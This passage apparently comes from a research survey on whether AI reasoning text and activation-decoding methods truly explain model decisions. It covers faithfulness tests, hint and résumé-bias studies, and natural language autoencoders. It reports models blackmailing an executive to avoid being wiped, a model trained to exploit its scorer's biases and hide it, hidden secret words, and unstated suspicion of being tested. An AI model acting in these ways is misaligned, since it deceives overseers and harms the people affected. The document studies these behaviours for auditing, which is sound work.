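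The paper's main aim was speed. The original robot needed about five seconds to write its text and choose each action. The fastest version acts on partly outdated text while it updates the text in the background, and it succeeded in 77.5% of simulated trials, compared with 70.3% for the original. The plan changes by only 8.4% on average from one step to the next, so an old plan is usually still right. But the robot can't be getting its precise, current information about where things are from text that describes a slightly earlier moment.

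In driving models, the written reasoning sometimes seems to have no effect on the car's path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that two models' paths barely changed when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the camera images and the record of the car's motion. It concludes that these models produce the reasoning in parallel with the path. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) finds that written reasoning helps weaker robot and driving models but has no effect on stronger ones or makes them worse.

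Two papers that replaced the reasoning text of the same robot policy, DeepThinkVLA, reached opposite conclusions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave the robot a wrong instruction, then replaced its reasoning with the text it had generated under the right one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction. The text overrode the instruction, so it affected the robot's decision. The tasks came from LIBERO's Goal suite, where the scene doesn't identify the task.

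*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) instead altered single claims, for example by changing "grasp" to "release" or "is now holding" to "is now not holding". Task success didn't change significantly. Reversing the choice of action changed the gripper's approach by only 0.1 mm and its open-or-close command in 18.8% of cases. Replacing the text with gibberish had a larger effect on both.

The results are compatible if the policy uses its text to identify the task but relies on the camera to decide when to close the gripper. In the same run, the explanation "the robot reached for the bowl because it had written that the bowl was the target" could then be true, while "it closed the gripper because it had written that it should grasp" would be false. The way the researchers produced the replacement text may also matter, as experiments on language-model agents suggest.

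### Did the wish to survive cause the blackmail?

In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, a language model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. Alex reads in the company's emails that Kyle, an executive, will wipe it at five o'clock and is having an affair. Some models blackmail Kyle, and their reasoning text may include a sentence such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The obvious explanation is that the model blackmailed Kyle to survive.

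Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether such sentences affect what the model does. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four publicly available reasoning models. For every sentence, they kept the text before it and had the model write 100 new continuations from that point. These show what the model tends to do when it writes something else there.

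The simplest measure compares the outcomes when the original sentence is present with the outcomes when a sentence of a different meaning takes its place. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities, P, is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

Here x ranges over the possible outcomes, which Macar and colleagues sorted into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. Suppose there were only two outcomes, and the model blackmailed Kyle in 60% of continuations with the sentence and 57% without it. The divergence would be 0.57 ln(0.57/0.60) + 0.43 ln(0.43/0.40), or about 0.002. If the rate without the sentence were 20% instead, the divergence would be about 0.33.

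This measure can understate a sentence's importance, because a model that loses an idea may write it again two sentences later. The researchers therefore removed the idea wherever it came back and resampled from there. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of removals needed before its idea stops coming back. They then recalculated the divergence using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

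All types of sentence seemed about equally important by the simple measure. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle about exposing the affair, had a larger effect than other types by the stricter measure. Sentences about self-preservation had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of roughly two to four percentage points in the rate of blackmail in the two-outcome example. Self-preservation sentences also disappeared after the fewest removals in all four models, about one to four.

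Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences work more like rationalisations than causes. The model may also write about its survival partly because the prompt instructs it to analyse what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

The larger effect of planning sentences shows where the model commits to an action, but not why. A model that has written a plan to threaten Kyle has already largely decided to do so, so removing the plan removes most of the decision. The reason for the decision may lie in the model's earlier realisation that the affair gives it leverage.

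The results also don't rule out that the threat of being wiped drove the blackmail. The emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, and they could influence every continuation without the model ever writing about survival. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it isn't definitive, because their method can't detect a motive that exists only in the model's internal activations. They still consider it suggestive, since a model usually has to write out its goals and conclusions to work through a complicated situation.

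Testing whether the agent had an unwritten survival motive would require changing the situation. An experimenter could keep the affair but remove the planned wipe, much as the team at Google DeepMind moved the shutdown order to a point where it could no longer interrupt the task. If the blackmail continued at the same rate, survival would be a poor explanation.

This also affects how investigators should read the reasoning text from the Hugging Face incident. In its analysis, METR tagged the motives that agents expressed. It would also have tagged Alex's sentences about survival, even though removing them made almost no difference to what the models did.

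### Why handwritten edits mislead

Macar and colleagues could have tested the sentences more easily by writing replacements themselves, as earlier researchers had. To compare that approach with resampling, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. A person wrote some of these sentences, other models wrote some, and the same model wrote others in a different context. For the rest, the researchers resampled the model at that point in its reasoning until it produced a sentence with the right meaning.

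The borrowed and handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final outcome. The model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten sentences changed the plan in the surrounding text in 64.7% of cases, nearly as often as the model's own (67.4%). The model therefore did react to the handwritten sentences, but it seems to have returned to its original course afterwards.

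*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes the same problem, encountered by researchers who wanted a model to follow inserted advice. After an insertion, the model either stopped reasoning at once or started the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But", discarded the advice and carried on as before. To prevent this, the researchers rewrote the advice in the model's own style and blocked such words for the next 200 tokens.

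An edit may have no effect because the original sentence was irrelevant, or because the model detected that the edit was out of place. This could help explain the disagreement over DeepThinkVLA. The edits that had almost no effect reversed individual phrases, often producing claims that the camera image contradicted, while the replacement that did have an effect was text the policy had written itself.

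Resampling has its own weakness, which is that it can change two things at once. A sentence that the model generates to express doubt may also announce a new plan, and the plan could be what changes the outcome.

The same caution applies to large benchmarks built on insertions. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open reasoning models by starting their reasoning with a subtly flawed passage written by another model, o3. It counts an output as faithful if it meets two conditions. First, both with and without the insertion, the reasoning and the answer must support the same conclusion or explicitly identify the flaw that justifies a change. Second, the insertion must change the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. As the second condition is written, a model that noticed the mistake, corrected it openly and kept its original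 answer would fail. However, most of the failures came from breaking the first condition, so this can account for only part of the total.

### Hints and names that never appear in the text

A sentence in a model's reasoning can affect the outcome and still have been caused by something the model never mentions. Macar and colleagues studied this by asking a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions. They asked each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

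They then transplanted the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, starting with one sentence, then two, and so on. At each length, they had the model finish answering the question 100 times. Any remaining effect of the hint had to come through the transplanted text. The rate of the hinted answer generally rose gradually as the text got longer, and no single sentence was responsible for the rise. Without the hint, the model didn't immediately correct the transplanted reasoning.

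Part of this rise was to be expected, because the researchers had selected text that ended in the hinted answer, and a model is more likely to complete any argument as it nears its conclusion. Text that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, also appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. That finding doesn't depend on the selection of finished arguments, because it covers the full set of texts.

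Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the model reasons towards an answer, and the hint affects many small choices along the way, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The model doesn't start with the professor's answer and then invent an argument for it. They point out that hints usually fail to change the answer, which would be surprising if the model simply adopted them. Because the bias is spread over all the sentences in such a text, a person looking for a single dishonest one might not find it.

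Their résumé study shows how this could affect a decision about a person. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The researchers used eight résumés, each in versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. They measured a group's effect as the average change in the probability of a "yes" after the model wrote a sentence from that group.

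Some of the most common sentences that pushed the model towards "no" described the candidate as overqualified. A "no" followed the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" 99% of the time, but that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Someone who only looked for sentences that go with rejections would have mistaken it for a cause.

The name influenced which sentences the model wrote. Sentences with a stronger effect on the decision tended to be more common for one group of candidates than for another, but the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression, the presence or absence of certain kinds of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. The link was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This analysis was observational, so the percentage is less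 certain than the effects the researchers measured by resampling.

Suppose the model rejects a candidate after writing that her last job was too senior. The explanation "It rejected her because it considered her overqualified" may be true, in that the model would have been more likely to accept her without that sentence. But the model might not have written that sentence if the same résumé had carried another name. If so, the answer to the contrastive question "why her and not him?" is the name, and the written reasoning doesn't give that answer.

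### How often the cause is missing

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model's answer, and counts how often the model left the hint out of what it wrote. These models first write reasoning text, then an answer for the user, which can include an explanation. The hint was mentioned in the reasoning text in 87.9% of cases, in the answer in only 32.9%, and in neither in 11.8%. A user who sees only the answer will therefore usually miss a cause that someone with access to the reasoning could find.

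The 87.9% figure probably overstates faithfulness, since it comes from a keyword search. A model could mention the professor's opinion, appear to dismiss it, and choose the professor's answer anyway. Older tests that looked for an acknowledgement of the hint found much lower rates. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The gap may be due as much to the difference in definition as to any progress. Monitoring may even be getting harder for the strongest models. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored.

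In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers insert a reason for leaving something out into a model's reasoning, such as a claim that fringe groups have misused Einstein's name. If the model's answer then leaves out Einstein, they check whether it discloses that reason. This makes omissions from the model's explanation easier to identify, because the researchers know exactly what they added. In general, the inserted reasoning affects the models' answers, but the models don't disclose its influence.

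Reasoning text can also fail by fitting the opposite decision equally well. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as those for pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly with its answer. The comparison left out the sentences in which the models attributed their answer to a source, and these may have contained the deciding reason. The rest of the text would do little to explain why the model gave one answer rather than the other.

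One way to make a model's explanation more testable is to ask it to predict its own behavior. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify a text, edit it as little as possible to change their own classification, and then classify the edited version. If the label changes, the edit has identified something that affects the model's decision. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Asking the models to name the reasons for their decision before editing made the edits smaller and closer to what human annotators considered important, but those edits changed the models' decisions less often.

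## Explanations decoded from an agent's internal activations

In the hint experiments, researchers caught models using a hint they hadn't mentioned, but only because the researchers had planted it and knew what to look for. The blackmail experiment did not rule out an unwritten survival motive. The main argument for reading a network's activations instead of trusting its text is that anything that affects its next action does so through those activations, whether or not it appears in words.

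Older tools for reading activations work from a fixed list. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks an activation into a weighted sum of learned directions called features, and a person or another model must label each one. Other methods train a language model to answer questions about an activation, but someone has to think of the right question. A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, writes a free-form description of the activation without a list or a question.

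### From numbers to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it. Here the compressed form is a few short passages of English. The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study and works as follows:

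1. Researchers run the original model on some text and record its activation h at one token and one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation, z.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces an activation, AR(z).
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring AR(z) closer to h.

The quantity that training reduces is the average squared distance between the two activations:

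L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation more accurately. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which compares L with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

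This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to this style. The verbalizer therefore learned to describe a model's thinking from another model's guesses, much as the Frogger system learned its reasons from human players.

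### What the explanations turned up

In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. A narrative of the log could describe the mismatch but couldn't show where 491 came from. The decoded explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool and then relied on that earlier result. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

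In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers looked for faulty training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

The researchers also used a version of the blackmail scenario in which Kyle is an engineer who is going to retire the model. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its reasoning text in that run. But one decoded explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it. References to testing appeared in the explanations more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and generally less often when the prompts were more realistic. The explanations also changed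 as expected when the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from a representation of being tested. The explanations indicated awareness of testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote about being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the explanations for recurring themes, because the details are often invented. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

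The absence of a theme from an explanation is also weak evidence, because each autoencoder is trained to read only one layer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for six models trained to hide a secret word, an autoencoder trained on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer than when given one from layer 24. Finding no sign of a motive at layer 24 therefore doesn't show that the model has none.

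### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to treating a good reconstruction as evidence that the text is true. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim might be enough to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the new claim was true.

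The extreme case is a private code, which only the verbalizer and reconstructor can interpret. Suppose the robot at the junction has just four possible activations, and the pair has learned one of these codes:

| What the activation encodes | Code in nonsense | Code in fluent English |
|---|---|---|
| Key left, door open | zub | The robot is low on battery |
| Key left, door closed | mip | The robot is avoiding a person |
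| Key right, door open | tor | The robot is looking for its charger |
| Key right, door closed | fen | The robot has lost its map |

Each text goes with exactly one activation, so the reconstructor can rebuild all four perfectly and the FVE is 1. Neither code explains anything, and the fluent one is worse because a reader would believe it. The penalty that keeps the verbalizer's style readable would discourage the nonsense but gives much less protection against fluent falsehoods.

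Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording but weaker evidence against the fluent code in the table, since a French sentence about a low battery could still identify the first activation.

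They also deleted claims one at a time. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that all these claims were about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing. Removing false claims related to the topic also did more damage than removing unrelated ones. This is what one would expect if the score depends on closeness to the subject and true claims are usually the closest.

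*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the objection more directly by making one claim in an explanation false. The altered explanations still matched the right activation out of 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals. When the reconstruction score was used to distinguish true explanations from altered ones, the 95% interval for its performance ran from 0.471 to 0.728, where 0.5 is chance. The score may carry a little information about truth, but far too little to rely on.

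### How many of the claims are false?

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split explanations into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the text the original model had read. For the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models, between 76.3% and 92.6% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one text gave a singer's stage name and real name. The explanation correctly indicated that a real name was due, but gave several invented ones.

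These figures don't measure how often the explanations are wrong about the network, because an activation could contain something the text so far doesn't support, such as a plan to end a line with a certain rhyme. A language model given only the explanations could also pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in theirs. The teams used different models and judges, so their results may not conflict, but neither found that training made the claims more accurate.

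Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and an explanation correctly narrows this to left or right. Those two directions average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than it was without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement. To reward such statements, Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, changes the training signal. It adds random noise to the activation and has the reconstructor recover the original from the noisy version and the explanation together. "Left or right" then helps, because it rules out two directions that the noisy version left plausible. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor does over a range of noise levels.

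The table compares the two methods. The last two columns give a score out of 100 for predicting, from the explanation alone, whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Predicting the response, standard | Predicting the response, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
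| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

This is an improvement, but most claims are still unsupported. The new signal doesn't reward truth either. Both codes in the robot example would do well under it, because each text still identifies one activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that richer feedback doesn't guarantee that the source supports an explanation or that the explanation is faithful to how the network works.

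### Checking single claims

A score for a whole explanation can hide a false claim among true ones. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, therefore changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and measured the effect on the reconstruction:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with claim c made false)

The score r is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, and only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing the text left the score high, but masking its content words made it fall sharply, so the score depended mostly on the general subject matter.

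The 2.1% is a lower bound. In a control where the activation encoded the topic, the same kind of test detected it only 28% of the time. Dingeto also found that simple decoders recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic, so many of the details were probably never in the activations for the verbalizer to decode.

To test whether private codes arise in practice, Dingeto trained small models on templated stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same explanations, dependence on wording in the coded parts fell from 53–89% of cases to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The false words had acquired a meaning that only the original pair shared, as "push red" did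 in Jacob and colleagues' game.

To fix this, Dingeto trains the model under study instead of the verbalizer. During training, the method, RECAP, adds small predictors that reward the model for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. An auditor can then train a separate decoder, called a probe, to check each claim about those facts. In the template world, the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the probe scored a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. The probe remained accurate when an adversary rewrote explanations to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high.

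The check covers only facts chosen in advance, and developers can't add it to a finished model. It also shows only what an activation contains. When Dingeto altered the activations at the layer the probe read, the model's behaviour barely changed. A robot could likewise store the position of the lamp, state it truthfully and never use it to decide where to turn.

### Why auditors find them useful anyway

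Decoded explanations can help an investigator even if many of their statements are false, as long as a few suggest something worth checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned from an invented research paper that the scorer favoured chocolate. Auditing agents with access to the decoded explanations could identify the root cause of the behaviour without seeing any training data, which the researchers hadn't reliably achieved with earlier tools.

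The explanations didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours, and they gave no advantage when agents could limit their search to the early training data that contained the invented paper. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scoring system behind them. Even so, the researchers knew the true cause because they had planted it, so the results are evidence that the explanations can lead an auditor to it.

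In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest of the four models they tested. Reuse is useful because training an autoencoder is expensive and developers fine-tune their models often. They also subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions trained to conceal a secret word. The verbalizer's description of the difference named the word for most of these versions.

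In another test, they combined the activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The verbalizer named the expected fourth word in 80% to 87% of descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Much of what it writes must therefore come from the activation, even if it also invents details.

Šekrst and Geld reply that the advice to confirm explanations by other means is hardest to follow where the explanations matter most. When a model in use may be hiding an objective, no researcher has planted that objective, so there is no known answer to check the explanation against. They also doubt the evidence that the model suspected it was being tested, because a state that only responded to artificial-looking prompts would have changed in the same way under all three manipulations.

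### Editing the explanation to change the action

Šekrst and Geld want each claim about what a state does to face a test that could refute it. Their model is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing the internal feature for Texas with one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. A decoded explanation can make such a test cheaper, because the reconstructor turns edited text back into numbers. For the robot at the junction, the steps would be:

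1. Decode the activation just before the turn. Suppose the text includes "there is a key in the left corridor".
2. Change that claim to "the left corridor is empty" and leave the rest alone.
3. Rebuild an activation from each version and take the difference, Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text).
4. Add the difference to the robot's real activation and see whether it becomes less likely to turn left.

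Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the difference to a chosen fraction α of the activation's length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The simpler alternative is to replace h with the activation rebuilt from the edited text. But with an FVE of 0.7, this would also discard everything the explanation didn't capture, and the robot might turn right because of that loss. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns of the same problem with features. Its suggested controls include an edit that changes nothing, a change of equal size in another direction, and measurements of behaviour that the edit shouldn't affect.

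Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on a couplet that Opus 4.6 was about to finish with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to refer to mice instead of rabbits and changed the rhymes to match. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the line could end in "mouse" or "house" instead, but this worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

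The rabbit test is weakened by the fact that the edited text contained the word "mouse", which may simply have made that word more likely. Changing "plans to turn left" to "plans to turn right" would have the same problem. A better test would edit the supposed reason without mentioning the action.

In their second experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula rewarding even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference at a single token. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. The result is fragile because the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

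Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice, but they don't think this establishes that the state was a belief about reward. The added difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. Editing claims known to be false as well could help narrow this down. If reversing a false claim changed the action just as much, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can steer the model, but not that the original explanation was right.

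There seems to be no published test of this kind on an agent choosing actions in an environment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their explanation of the rigged tool by another method and didn't edit it. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) swapped decoded concepts such as "black hole" for others. This shifted language models' answers in the predicted direction, but the models were completing statements rather than choosing actions.

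Work on agents has so far edited activations directly, as Mini and colleagues did in their maze. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes scaling selected features inside a robot policy, adding only the resulting difference to its activation, and measuring how the robot then behaves. This is close to the test, which also requires editing a sentence.

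*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a reason not to assume the test would succeed. A decoder could predict fairly well, from activations near the end of an agent's reasoning, how firmly the agent had settled on an action. But when the researchers added a direction associated with a particular action, the agent switched to that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size.

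The blackmail scenario would be a good place to try the full test. Researchers could take a model that declines to blackmail Kyle, change "constructed scenario" to "real situation" in its decoded explanations, and add the difference back while it decides. If this led to blackmail more often than a random change or an edit to an irrelevant claim did, it would be the first good evidence that the decoded suspicion had affected the decision.
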